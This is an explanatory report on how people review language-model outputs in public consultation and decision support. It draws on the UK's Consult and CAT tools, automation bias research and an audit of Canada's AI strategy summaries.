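# Human review of language model outputs in public deliberation and decision support

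## What it means for a person to review a model's output

A language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce text of its own. Governments, hospitals and online platforms use such models to shorten, sort and draft documents, and they commonly ask a person to review the output. The reviewer checks the output before or after it is used and can correct or reject it. Review is needed because a model returns an answer even when it has no grounds for one, and the answer's tone doesn't show whether it has any. A database with no matching record, by contrast, returns nothing, as *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) points out in its review of 122 studies on accountability for language models.

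The work of checking a model's output depends on the kind of output. Labels are the smallest kind. The model assigns a theme, meaning a category of argument or concern, to one response to a public consultation, and a reviewer can compare the two in seconds. Summaries condense a meeting, a medical record or thousands of responses. Draft statements express what a group might agree on, or explain to readers why a post is misleading. Case digests shorten a file for the official who will decide the case. Advice goes further than the other kinds because it proposes a diagnosis or decision.

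In public deliberation, the output stands for what many people said. In practice, a minister who is given a four-page summary of 20,000 responses reads only the summary. If it omits an objection, the respondent who raised it will rarely find out, and nobody knows all the responses well enough to notice the omission from memory. In decision support, the output informs one person's decision about a patient, an applicant or a claim. That person is usually also the reviewer and may already know the case. A few misfiled responses among 20,000 change little unless they lean the same way, but an error in one applicant's file has no other cases to offset it.

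### What to ask of any arrangement

Institutions often announce "human review" and leave it there. Chaturvedi and colleagues found that the literature invokes oversight without stating who reviews, on what evidence, or with what authority to overrule. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare the habit to greenwashing: the phrase "human in the loop" suggests safety and tells the listener nothing about what the human does. Some plain questions get past the phrase:

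1. Who reviews? It may be a subject expert, a general official, a volunteer, or one of the people whose words went into the output.
2. At what stage does the review happen, before anyone relies on the output or after?
3. What does the reviewer see: the output alone, the output next to its source, or the source first?
4. Can the reviewer overrule the model?
5. Who answers for the result when it is wrong?
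6. What share of the outputs does anyone check?

Sometimes no one is specifically assigned to review a model's output. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that companies selling chat products warn that the system can make mistakes and recommend checking its answers, which leaves much of the reviewing to users. Organisations with more at stake can divide the work among several people. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sketches a hospital in which a radiologist corrects individual reports as they appear, a system designer watches for declining accuracy across many scans, and a compliance officer can demand retraining based on patient reports.

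A reviewer may have the authority to overrule a system but little practical ability to do so. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor, gives an example from Poland. Between 2014 and 2019, the country's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, each with a different level of support. Client advisers were authorized to change the category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes. Gaube and colleagues describe the general danger that people end up responsible for preventing harm without the means to do so.

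### In the loop and on the loop

A human in the loop must act on each output before it takes effect, while a human on the loop watches the system as a whole and steps in when something looks wrong. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes the two roles by what happens if the person does nothing. With a human in the loop, no output takes effect, whereas with a human on the loop, outputs continue to take effect until someone stops them.

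A small design change can move a supervisor from in the loop to on the loop. The supervisor is in the loop if the system waits for their approval, and on the loop if it proceeds unless they object within a minute. The timing of a review also affects what the reviewer can change. Someone who reads the week's logs on Friday can change next week's outputs but not that week's. If the system holds the outputs until Friday, the reviewer can still stop any of them. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) gives an example of after-the-fact review, in which tutors read records of students' chats with an AI system and give feedback on its answers.

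These terms are confusing partly because aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning each use "human in the loop" in their own way. In machine learning, the human may be someone who labels training examples and never checks a finished output. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds another position, "over the loop", for people who set objectives and look at aggregate performance. They can cover many outputs, but they learn late about harm to any one individual.

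None of these positions guarantees scrutiny. Even a person in the loop can give only nominal review, which is sign-off without real scrutiny of the output. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, matched tax records against the income that welfare recipients had reported and produced debt notices from the discrepancies. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices, but according to the EDPS account, many processed them without proper review because internal targets rewarded the volume of notices over their accuracy. Baum and Laux conclude that a well-prepared person on the loop may protect people better than a perfunctory one in the loop. Their argument is conceptual and doesn't rest on measurements, but it does explain why counting approvals is a poor way to judge review, since the count doesn't distinguish an approval after ten minutes' reading from one after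 two seconds.

### False statements and omissions

Suppose a shopkeeper answers a council's consultation: "I support the bus lane, as long as vans can still unload outside my shop before ten." One summary reads, "The respondent opposes the bus lane because of deliveries." Another reads, "The respondent supports the bus lane." The first contains an error of statement, because the shopkeeper didn't oppose the bus lane. The second contains an error of omission. What it says is true, but it leaves out the condition about unloading, so the council could count it as support for a scheme that bans unloading all day.

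Omissions are harder to check for than false statements. A reviewer can check a false statement, such as the claim that the shopkeeper opposes the lane, by looking for the passage that should support it. To find an omission, the reviewer has to read the whole source, decide what matters in it, and then see whether the summary includes it. An experienced reader may suspect a gap, for example when a hospital summary mentions no medicines, but can confirm it only by checking the source. This takes ten seconds for the shopkeeper's sentence, but for a long medical record it takes most of the work that the summary was supposed to save.

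Medicine has the best counts so far of the errors reviewers find. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians wrote 147 sets of comments on AI summaries of patients' charts. The comments were mostly favourable, but *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the physicians identified 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations (statements that the source does not support). The true number of omissions could well be higher, since these are only the ones the physicians noticed. The difference between the two kinds of error was smaller in an evaluation of emergency department summaries that *OmitEHR* also cites, where 47% of summaries contained omissions and 42% contained hallucinations.

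A second model could do some of this checking, but it may miss omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, removed facts from some clinical notes, added or altered facts in others, and asked models to score each flawed note against its unaltered version. Across eight designs, the models scored the flawed note lower 79% to 94% of the time when content had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when facts had been removed. Chance would be 50%. Performance improved when the procedure first listed the facts in the consultation transcript and then looked for each one in the note. A human reviewer has to go back to the source in the same way. Even so, the more sensitive of the two methods that did this flagged only 37% of the notes with omissions.

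People may not share this weakness to the same degree. Fox and colleagues point to a separate study with planted errors, in which physicians caught omissions at roughly the same rate as factual errors. Reviewers therefore won't necessarily miss what is absent, but finding it takes a lot of work. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing, goes further and argues that meaningfully verifying a general-purpose model's analysis means repeating the work the model was meant to take over. This seems right for omissions but too strong for statements, because a reviewer can often trace a claim to a page without redoing the analysis.

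### Automation bias and anchoring

Even a reviewer with the source on the desk may not use it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and overlook evidence against it. The formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, which *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes in a study of hiring, describes automated cues taking the place of "vigilant information seeking". It covers both following a wrong suggestion and failing to notice a problem because the machine raised no alarm. (That literature calls the second of these an "omission error", which is a lapse by the person and has nothing to do with a summary that leaves something out.)

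The review *Augmentation or erosion?* identifies an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of the effect in medicine. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. For very experienced readers, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The product was fake and the errors were frequent, so the figures do not apply directly to clinical practice, but they show that expertise reduces the effect without eliminating it. Fluent prose could plausibly make reviewers more compliant than a bare rating does, but the studies in the review did not test this.

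Anchoring is the influence of a first answer on a later judgement, in this case of the model's answer on the reviewer's. It can affect even attentive reviewers. A reviewer who sees a response already labelled "cost" asks whether that label is defensible, and it usually is, even if the same reviewer would have chosen "fairness" without seeing the model's label. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an experiment in which participants saw a risk score before deciding. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in them.

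The obvious countermeasure is blind review, in which the person judges the material before seeing the model's answer, then compares the two. This protects the independence that makes a second opinion useful. But it takes as much time as doing the task by hand, so an organisation that adopted the model to save time will rarely apply it to everything. Reviewers can also lose their independence gradually. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who has supervised an intensive-care warning system for so long that its predictions have changed the clinician's own sense of which patients are in danger. Hiding one prediction would not undo that effect.

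### Bainbridge and the work that automation leaves over

The difficulty of keeping a person ready to correct a machine is older than language models. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described process plants and flight decks where designers had automated whatever they could, leaving the operator mostly to monitor the system and take over when something failed. Bainbridge argued that this arrangement erodes the skills it relies on. Skills fade without use and rarely used knowledge becomes harder to recall, so a former expert who has spent years watching a machine is out of practice when it fails. Handling the failure is also likely to require more skill than usual. The first generation of monitors could draw on what they had learned as manual operators, but Bainbridge doubted that later generations would have that experience.

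People are also bad at monitoring. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when little was happening on it. Making operators keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If the computer is there because human judgement was not good enough, the human also has no clear basis for deciding that the computer is wrong. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The last irony in the paper is that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice.

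Not all of this applies to text. A reviewer of summaries has something new to read every time, unlike a person watching a steady dial, and a language model makes many mistakes that an ordinary careful reader can recognise. But the argument about practice applies fairly well. An official who used to read 500 consultation responses a week knew what people were angry about and could tell when a summary seemed wrong, but one who has only ever read summaries has no such knowledge to check them against.

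### Review rate and detection rate

Two figures decide how many errors a review catches. The review rate is the share of all outputs that a person checks. The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer notices among those he or she checks. If the reviewer picks outputs at random, the share of all wrong outputs caught is one multiplied by the other:

10% review rate × 90% detection rate = 9% of wrong outputs caught

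A reviewer who catches 90% of the errors they see, but sees only a tenth of the material, misses 91% of all errors. Reviewing everything does not make up for a low detection rate. In the mammogram experiment, readers looked at every image, but inexperienced readers reached the correct rating in only a fifth of the cases where the suggestion was wrong. To catch more than half of all errors, the share of material reviewed and the share of errors detected in it must both be above half, and even 70% for each catches only 49%. Triage, which sends the riskiest or most doubtful outputs to reviewers first, can improve on these figures if the sorting is good, because the reviewed outputs then contain a disproportionate share of the errors. Without good sorting, a higher review rate just takes more of the reviewers' time.

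Checking a small sample of outputs leaves most errors uncaught, but reviewers can still use it to estimate how often the model is wrong. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) gives 10% of decision logs as an example sampling rate for audits.

The detection rate is much harder to measure than the review rate, because nobody has a list of the errors that reviewers missed. The checklist suggests tracking how often reviewers override the system, but a low figure could mean either a good model or an inattentive reviewer. Seeded errors, which are known mistakes deliberately placed among the outputs, give a direct measure. The checklist recommends regular exercises with them wherever they neither harm individuals nor disturb the operators' work. Bainbridge thought a similar practice, artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert,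 would be a mistake because operators would stop trusting the system.

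## How British officials check AI analysis of public consultations

A British government department usually publishes its proposals and invites the public to comment before it changes a policy. Officials traditionally read some of the answers to each question, draw up a list of themes, and then go through all the answers noting which themes each one contains. The report that ministers read includes the number of answers containing each theme. The government runs about 600 consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses, so the reading can take months and departments often pay contractors to do it.

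Two government tools now use language models for most of this work. The Incubator for AI, a team of government engineers, built Consult for use across departments. The Department for Transport and the Alan Turing Institute, a national research institute for data science, built the Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) for the department's own consultations. In both tools, the model reads all the answers to a question and proposes a list of themes, officials edit and approve it, and the model then labels each answer with the approved themes it contains.

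In Consult's first live test, officials checked every label. Users of CAT must test the list of themes against a random sample of answers, but they do not have to check the labels. A wrong label miscounts one answer, whereas a missing theme affects everyone who raised it, because the model cannot assign their answers to it. Checking the list also takes far less work than checking the labels.

### The F1 score

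Both teams measure how closely the model's labels match a reviewer's with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, explain it with a response to which the model assigned themes A and B and the reviewer assigned A, B and C. The calculation has three steps:

- Precision, the share of the model's themes that the reviewer also chose: 2 of 2 = 1
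- Recall, the share of the reviewer's themes that the model found: 2 of 3 = 0.67
- F1 = 2 × (1 × 0.67) ÷ (1 + 0.67) = 0.8

The formula penalises both kinds of mistake. If the model ticked all ten themes on a list when the reviewer chose three, its recall would be perfect, but its precision would be 0.3 and its F1 score 0.46. The Consult team calculates the score for each response and then averages the scores, so a long answer with many themes counts no more than a short one.

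F1 treats the reviewer's labels as correct, though Makinson and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may be wrong. In an earlier evaluation, two reviewers chose exactly the same themes for only 62% of responses, and the F1 score between them was 0.81. F1 also gives every theme equal weight, so missing a safety objection lowers the score no more than missing a complaint about paperwork.

### Checking every label in Scotland

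In early 2025 the Scottish Government tried Consult on more than 2,000 responses to a consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures, such as lip fillers. Four officials who worked on the policy approved the themes. For each of six open questions, they received a short list of proposed themes, the longer list that existed before the model merged similar themes, and three sample answers per theme. The officials found three samples too few, so the engineers provided ten. The officials could merge, split, add or reword themes. An engineer then revised the list, and the group repeated the process until everyone agreed.

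The officials found this exhausting, and it did not get easier with practice. Because nobody could edit a theme after sign-off, they felt the list had to be perfect. But they also made changes that depended on knowing the policy. For example, they split one theme about all "protected characteristics" (attributes such as age and disability that equality law covers) into a separate theme for each one. Makinson and colleagues concluded that the procedure would not scale.

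Six reviewers then divided all the labelled answers among themselves. Each reviewer saw one answer at a time beside the list of themes, with the model's choices already ticked, and could change the ticks before saving. The review was therefore not blind. The reviewers left the model's themes unchanged for 60% of answers, and the average F1 score was 0.76.

The median review took only 23 seconds, but most answers were short. Answers reviewed in 20 to 30 seconds averaged 48 words, which an adult can read in about 12 seconds, leaving about the same time to look over a list of 10 to 18 themes. Reviewers spent more than a minute on the longest answers, which averaged 138 words, and changed more labels on them, so they do seem to have been reading. They added themes 1,671 times and removed them 763 times, so most of their corrections were for things the model had left out. Omissions are easier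 to find here than in a summary of a long medical record because the whole source fits on the screen. How many errors the reviewers missed is unknown, because only one person checked each response and the test included no seeded errors.

The model and the reviewers disagreed most over the label "Other", which was for answers that gave a reason no listed theme covered. The model used it 47 times and the reviewers 793 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed the label "No reason given", so they had found a reason where the model had recorded none. Not all of these disagreements were the model's errors, because reviewers sometimes used "Other" for general negativity or overlooked a theme that was on the list.

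When the reviewers went back to these answers, they found that the model's original long list had included themes for most of them. Those themes had dropped out before labelling began, either when the model merged similar themes or when officials edited the list. The reviewers concluded that they should have trusted the model's first themes more. The model rarely detected missing themes during labelling, so people had to find them by reading the answers.

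Makinson and colleagues argue that the model's errors had little effect on the result, because policy depends more on the order of the themes than on exact counts. In four of the six questions, the average theme moved less than one place after the corrections. But four questions also had one theme that moved four or five places. On the question whose counts they print in full, the model ranked theme A first with 318 mentions and theme B second with 277. After the corrections, B led by 329 to 250. More than half of all removals on that question were of A, and nearly a third of the additions were of B, so the errors added up instead of cancelling out.

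### What ministers said about the test

The government announced in its press release, *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* (2025), that Consult had produced "nearly identical results" to officials. This is a fairly good description of the rankings, apart from the outliers, but a poor one of the labels, which reviewers changed for two in five responses.

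Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that no one should waste time on "something AI can do quicker and better". The test supports the claim that AI is quicker, but it could not have shown that AI is better. The scoring treated the reviewers' labels as the right answers, so the model could at best match the reviewers.

Jenni Minto, Scotland's public health minister, said in a press release that she was confident the government had heard people's strong views. Her confidence was reasonable, but officials had read every response by then. According to the same release, departments would soon use Consult on major consultations without reading each response. Officials would still review the themes and could search the sorted answers on a dashboard.

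The reviewers were more cautious. One said it would be "great not to have to do 100% checking", and others agreed that they needed to save time. But they still wanted some human checking, and they wanted more confidence in the labels before checking only a sample.

### From every response to a sample

Later tests used two reviewers on the same responses, which gave the model's scores something to be compared with.

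| Consultation | F1, model and reviewer | F1, two reviewers | Labels left unchanged | Two reviewers identical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scottish cosmetic procedures | 0.76 | not measured | 60% | not measured |
| Water sector review | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 | 64% to 69% | 55% |
| Disability benefits reform | 0.816 | 0.710 | 73% | 65% |

The water figures come from a review of the water sector in England and Wales. In a second press release, *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* (2025), the government reported that Consult agreed with one or both of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. This comparison favours Consult, which had two chances to match a group, while each group had only one. The like-for-like figures are the 64% to 69% in *Insights*, the Incubator for AI's collection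 of its evaluations.

One group left the model's labels unchanged for 64% of responses and the other for 69%. At least one group did so for 83%, and the two groups agreed on 55%. If these percentages all refer to the same responses, both groups left the labels unchanged for 64 + 69 − 83 = 50%. Only one group made a correction for another 33%, and both did for the remaining 17%. They made the same correction for only about 55 − 50 = 5%.

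So for a third of the responses, one reviewer saw something to fix and another did not. The reviewers may have preferred different themes, or each may have missed errors that the other caught. The figures fit both explanations, but only the second would mean that the detection rate was low.

They also weaken the government's claim that the tool is at least as accurate as people. When two reviewers separately correct the model's labels, each reviewer's version will be closer to the model's than to the other reviewer's, unless they make mostly the same corrections. This design therefore tends to produce a higher score between model and reviewer than between two reviewers, even if the model is no better than a person. The higher score does rule out the possibility that the model makes many obvious errors that every reviewer corrects in the same way.

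In one earlier test, people didn't start from the model's labels. Two policy advisers chose themes for 600 responses themselves, and a senior adviser decided the right answers, according to DSIT's *Consult*, the tool's official transparency record. The model matched the senior adviser on 62% of themes, and the two advisers did so on 70% to 73%. The advisers also made procedural mistakes, such as skipping a response, about 2.5% of the time, and the model made none. The record lists GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so a current model would probably do better. But testing whether it beats people would still require a comparison in which people choose themes independently.

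The water review also shows how quickly the share of answers that people check falls as consultations grow. The Independent Water Commission (2025) received 50,114 responses, most of them through campaign groups. The commission's account makes clear that experts only spot-checked the tool's results, which took them 22 hours. At the Scottish pace of 23 seconds an answer, they could have checked about 3,400 answers in that time. That is 7% of the total if every respondent answered only one open question, and less if they answered more.

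Policy experts read each of the long submissions from water companies, regulators and campaign organisations. This was a sensible use of their time, because the submissions were detailed and did not follow the questionnaire. But it also meant that members of the public, unlike these organisations, could not count on a person reading their responses.

The sample matters more when the published results are precise. In answer to one follow-up question, 361 people described the outcome they most wanted from the water system. The commission reported that 11% mentioned climate resilience, 10% holistic water management, and 9% regulation and accountability. One percentage point is fewer than four people, so a few wrong labels could change the order of these topics.

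The Department for Work and Pensions ran the largest check. Before deciding whether to use Consult on a consultation about health and disability benefits, it asked 125 people to review 87,738 answers. Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) reports that reviewers spent a median of 19 seconds on each answer. As in Scotland, they mostly corrected omissions, adding themes 19,047 times and removing them 6,498 times. After the consultation closed, reviewers checked another 200 answers to each of the 17 questions, with one reviewer per answer, in case the late responses differed from the early ones. The F1 score was 0.849, and the department decided to use Consult.

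A spot check of 200 answers is enough to estimate the share needing correction for each question to within about 6 percentage points. But the evaluation also gives a reason not to rely on one good average. On answers from a separate campaign, the scores in the first phase were only 0.42 and 0.46, and the two reviewers scored 0.48 with each other. In a second phase with single reviewers, the score rose to about 0.86, and the evaluation doesn't explain why.

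Consult has now supported 38 live consultations in 10 departments, according to *Innovation and prototyping*, a page of the government's digital roadmap, and the government plans to offer it to all central departments from 2027. How much time it saves depends on what officials need to produce. For an 800-response consultation on digital inclusion, the Incubator for AI found that the tool identified themes faster, but officials still had to read every response to write the full report. Councils testing a similar tool, PlanAI, on local development plans reached a similar view. MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) reports that one council with 3,000 comments and three months to process them called it powerful, but "not a replacement for officer expertise".

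### Why the Department for Transport checks themes first

The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) describes the tool's use on four live projects with about 200,000 answers. CAT runs a language model several times over the same answers in different random orders, as if several analysts were working separately, and then merges the themes from each run. Officials read a random sample of the answers and check the merged list against it. They can remove, reword, merge, split or add themes, and must justify each theme in a comment. The model then labels every answer several times, and CAT keeps a theme for an answer only if most of the runs assign it.

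Checking the labels after that is optional. The department gives several reasons. People choose whether to respond to a consultation, so the share of responses that mention a theme is not the share of the public that holds the view. A common view also doesn't necessarily deserve more influence on the decision than a rare one. The department's guidance therefore recommends phrases such as "a dominant view was" over exact percentages, and some wrong labels are acceptable in a report written that way. The department also points out that human coders make mistakes, and that officials reread answers to find quotations when they write the report.

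Checking every label takes far longer than reviewing the themes by reading a sample of answers. A consultation on driving test bookings drew an average of 25,600 answers to each of six questions. At the 19 to 23 seconds per answer that Consult's reviewers took, checking every label would have required between 800 and 1,000 hours. CAT's users reported that the theme review took an average of 160 minutes per 100 answers read. They are much slower per answer because they judge the whole list of themes and often want to discuss it with a colleague, but reading 120 answers to each of the six questions would take only about 19 hours.

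The theme review is necessary because CAT misses some themes. When the department compared CAT's unedited themes with 165 that people had drawn up independently, the tool had identified 124 of them (75%). On the worst question, it identified 57%. In live use, 90% of the themes on the officials' final lists were already on the tool's list, but the officials had started from that list, so the higher figure partly reflects what they were willing to accept.

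I find the department's argument persuasive for common themes and qualitative reports, but it is weaker when a report includes percentages, as the water commission's did.

### How many answers to read

The department built a calculator for working out how large a sample officials need. To build it, the department simulated 200,000 consultations with different numbers of responses and themes, recorded how often a random sample of a given size included at least 95% of the themes, and fitted a statistical model to the results. In the department's example, a question has 5,000 responses and 15 themes, each theme appears in at least 5% of the responses, and no response contains more than five themes. The calculator gives a sample size of 120 responses for officials to be about 95% confident that every theme appears at least once.

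A short calculation by hand comes close to this figure. Take the worst case, in which each theme appears in exactly 5% of responses. The chance that one randomly chosen response lacks a given theme is 0.95, so the chance that all *n* responses in the sample lack it is 0.95^n. With 15 themes, the chance of missing at least one is no more than 15 times that. Keeping it to 5% requires:

15 × 0.95^n ≤ 0.05

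0.95^n ≤ 1/300

n ≥ ln(300) ÷ −ln(0.95) ≈ 111.2, so n = 112

The required sample size depends heavily on the minimum prevalence and hardly at all on the total number of responses. A sample of 112 works about as well for 50,000 responses as for 5,000, so this kind of review stays manageable as consultations grow. If the rarest theme appears in 2% of responses instead of 5%, the required sample rises from 112 to 283.

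The calculation also assumes that an official will recognise a theme after seeing it once. One person's complaint about motorcycle parking may look like a stray remark until two more people make it. If an official needs to see a theme three times, and all 15 themes are at the 5% minimum, a sample of 120 will contain too few examples of at least one theme more than half the time. The department partly allows for this by treating the calculator's result as a starting point. Officials who find themes that the tool missed should keep reading until further answers contain no new themes.

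### Views that few people hold

A sample of 120 responses will often miss rare views. Suppose 25 of 5,000 respondents (0.5%) raise an objection. The chance that the sample includes none of them is 0.995^120, or about 55%. Officials would need to read about 600 responses for a 95% chance of seeing the objection at least once. Missing it could matter, because those 25 people may be the only respondents who use a particular kind of wheelchair or know about a flaw in the draft regulation.

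To deal with this, CAT searches for rare themes separately. The model reads every answer and picks out what the department calls "golden insights", points that only a few respondents make but that could matter for policy. Officials review these too, and the model then identifies which responses contain them. Across three of the live projects, 90% of the rare themes that officials approved were on the tool's original list.

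This is a sensible division of labour, since a model can read all 5,000 responses and an official can quickly judge whether a rare point is worth keeping. But the 90% figure gives little idea of how many rare views the model missed. Officials could add a missing view only if they came across it, and their sample gives them less than an even chance of seeing the objection above. Officials added no rare themes on the driving test consultation, which may mean that the model found them all or that officials didn't see the ones it missed. The department's blind tests don't show which is true, because they did not separate rare themes from common ones. Measuring what a finished summary leaves out requires a different method that starts from the individual responses.

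### Agreement with and without sight of the model's labels

The department tested the labels in two ways. In a blind test, people labelled answers without seeing the tool's labels, and the F1 score was 0.75 across 11 questions. In live projects, social researchers saw the tool's labels and changed those they disagreed with, and the F1 score was 0.93 across seven questions.

Anchoring, a risk the department notes, may explain some of the gap of 0.18, but the two tests also used different questions, answers and people. Crowd workers produced most of the blind labels, while researchers who knew the consultations checked the live ones. Blind scores for individual questions ranged from 0.62 to 0.90, so the choice of questions alone could account for much of the difference.

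Comparing the tool with people on the same question helps a little. For this the department used kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance. The correction matters because most themes don't apply to most answers. If two people each ticked 10% of the boxes at random, they would still agree on 82% of them, mostly by leaving the same boxes blank. Kappa is the agreement above that level as a share of the most there could be:

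kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

With 82% agreement expected by chance, an observed agreement of 91% gives a kappa of only 0.5. Two questions have kappas both between department researchers and between the tool and a researcher:

| Question | Did the researcher see the tool's labels? | Kappa, two researchers | Kappa, tool and researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
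| Transport survey of residents of Kharkiv, Ukraine | Yes | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Question 48 of the national transport strategy | No | 0.77 | 0.60 |

The researchers agreed with each other about equally well on both questions. The tool agreed with the first researcher more than a second researcher did when the first could see its labels, and less when they couldn't. Anchoring would produce this pattern, but there were only two questions, on different subjects, and the comparison between researchers used only 50 answers for each. The researchers on question 48 had also drawn up the themes together, which gave them a shared understanding that the tool lacked.

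Results from eight other questions suggest the opposite. Trained crowd workers labelled the answers blind, and on every question the tool agreed with the workers slightly more than the workers agreed with one another. But agreement among the workers was low, with kappas between 0.34 and 0.54, so this was an easier standard to meet. Departments could measure anchoring cleanly by giving the same answers to two randomly chosen groups of reviewers and showing the model's labels to only one group. This would cost little compared with the checks they have already run.

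### Why the model's own probabilities did not help

Reviewers could check only the doubtful labels if they had a way to identify them. The Department for Transport hoped to use token probabilities for this. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and it calculates a probability for each possible next token. CAT prompts the model to output "True" or "False" for whether a theme applies to an answer, and the probability of that token seems like a natural measure of confidence.

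Sorting the labels by the probability the model gave to "True" would have been no better than picking at random for finding errors. The probability was close to 100% for every label the department tested, including labels that human reviewers judged wrong. It measures how likely the model is to write "True" after that particular prompt, which is different from how likely the label is to be correct.

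CAT gives users a confidence interval for each theme's share of responses. The tool draws 1,000 random samples from the labelled answers, recalculates the share each time, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. This range shows how much the share might vary if a different but similar group of people had responded, but not how far off it might be because of wrong labels. For a theme assigned to 20% of 5,000 answers, the interval is about one percentage point either side, whether the model labelled every answer correctly or made the same mistake hundreds of times.

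The distinction matters because the department cites these intervals as one reason why officials needn't check the labels. In the blind test, the tool found 90% of the themes that people had assigned, but people had assigned only 71% of the themes it reported. If these figures are treated as rough overall rates, they imply that the tool assigned about a quarter more themes than people did. An error in one direction shifts the whole interval but barely changes its width.

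Disagreement between the model's repeated runs may be a better guide to which answers need an expert, and the department suggests using it that way. The runs must sometimes differ, since majority voting improved the labels, but the department has not yet tested whether they differ more often on wrong labels.

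## Auditing the official summaries of Canada's AI strategy consultation

The British tests measured whether a model sorted responses under the right themes. But ministers mostly read prose, and a correctly labelled response can still be missing from the final text. In October 2025 the Canadian government consulted the public about its next AI strategy and used language models to help write up the results. It then published the responses as open data, which allowed an outsider to measure what the official summaries left out.

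### What the government did and published

The consultation ran for 30 days. More than 11,300 people and organisations sent over 64,600 answers to 26 questions under eight topics. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the department in charge, describes its analysis in *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026). It used commercial survey software and built its own "classification pipeline" from Cohere's Command A, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, Anthropic's Claude Haiku and Google's Gemini Flash. The pipeline cleaned the answers, sorted them into themes and subthemes, and produced plain-language summaries. The department used the summaries to draft the report, paraphrasing some passages and copying others.

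ISED wrote that human reviewers "validated and refined" the models' analyses and ensured "comprehensive representation of all perspectives". They checked at several stages that the categories made sense and that the pipeline put at least 90% of responses into the right ones. BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* noted that ISED explained neither its prompts nor how it decided what counted as success. The department also didn't report how many responses the reviewers read or whether they saw the model's label first, so nobody can compare the 90% with the British scores. The figure covers only the sorting of responses, and ISED described no step in which someone compared the finished paragraphs with the responses.

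The department gave some thought to unusual views. Outside researchers suggested using reports from its expert task force to refine the search for "meaningful minority opinions". But according to meadowlakeNOW, a local news site, critics including the law professor Teresa Scassa considered the task force too close to industry. Its reports would probably be more useful for finding unusual technical proposals than for finding people who want no AI at all.

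The summaries are very short. The one on safe AI and public trust covers more than 2,700 submissions in 89 words. Its last sentence mentions "strong skepticism toward generative AI" and demands for strict regulation. ISED's *Engagements on Canada's next AI strategy*, the web page that introduces the report, covers the same topic in three bullet points and omits the skepticism.

Geist (2026), in *An Illusion of Consensus*, criticised the government for what it did not say about the results. The full report does state that respondents were divided between optimism and scepticism, and that its conclusions are not "a granular view" of the consultation, but it doesn't show how many people held each view. BetaKit later counted keywords in the responses and concluded that the public was divided (*We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*). When BetaKit asked how the pipeline had weighted responses,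 the minister's office referred it to the report and the data file.

Others relied on ISED's summary, including the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), which repeated the conclusion that commentators wanted a "balanced approach". The government released the strategy in June 2026 (*Conditional Endorsement*, 2026).

### How the audit scores a submission

Mahajan (2026), in *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, used the published responses to audit two of the eight summaries, those on education and skills and on safe AI and public trust. Participatory provenance means tracing what becomes of each person's submission when somebody summarises all of them. The core of the April 2026 version works as follows:

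1. Join each person's answers on a topic, up to three of them, into one submission.
2. Split the official summary of that topic into its sentences. Both summaries have six.
3. Run every submission and every sentence through an embedding model, a program that turns a text into a vector (here a list of 3,072 numbers). Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions.
4. Compare each submission with each sentence by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The submission's coverage score is the highest of its six similarities.
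5. Average the scores. Then pick six submissions at random, treat them as if they were the summary, and score everyone again. The average over 2,000 such draws is the baseline.
6. Flag every submission that scores more than one standard deviation (a measure of how widely the scores spread) below the average.

In symbols, where *e* is a submission's vector and *s*₁ to *s*₆ are the vectors of the summary sentences:

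coverage = max(cos(*e*, *s*₁), …, cos(*e*, *s*₆))

Consider a toy example in which each vector has only two numbers and a summary has two sentences. "Respondents want schools to teach AI" has the vector (1, 0), and "They also want AI courses for workers" has the vector (0.96, 0.28). All the vectors have length 1, so we can find the cosine similarity of two vectors by multiplying their first numbers, multiplying their second numbers, and adding the results. Submission C has the vector (0.8, 0.6), so its similarity to the second sentence is 0.8 × 0.96 + 0.6 × 0.28 ≈ 0.94.

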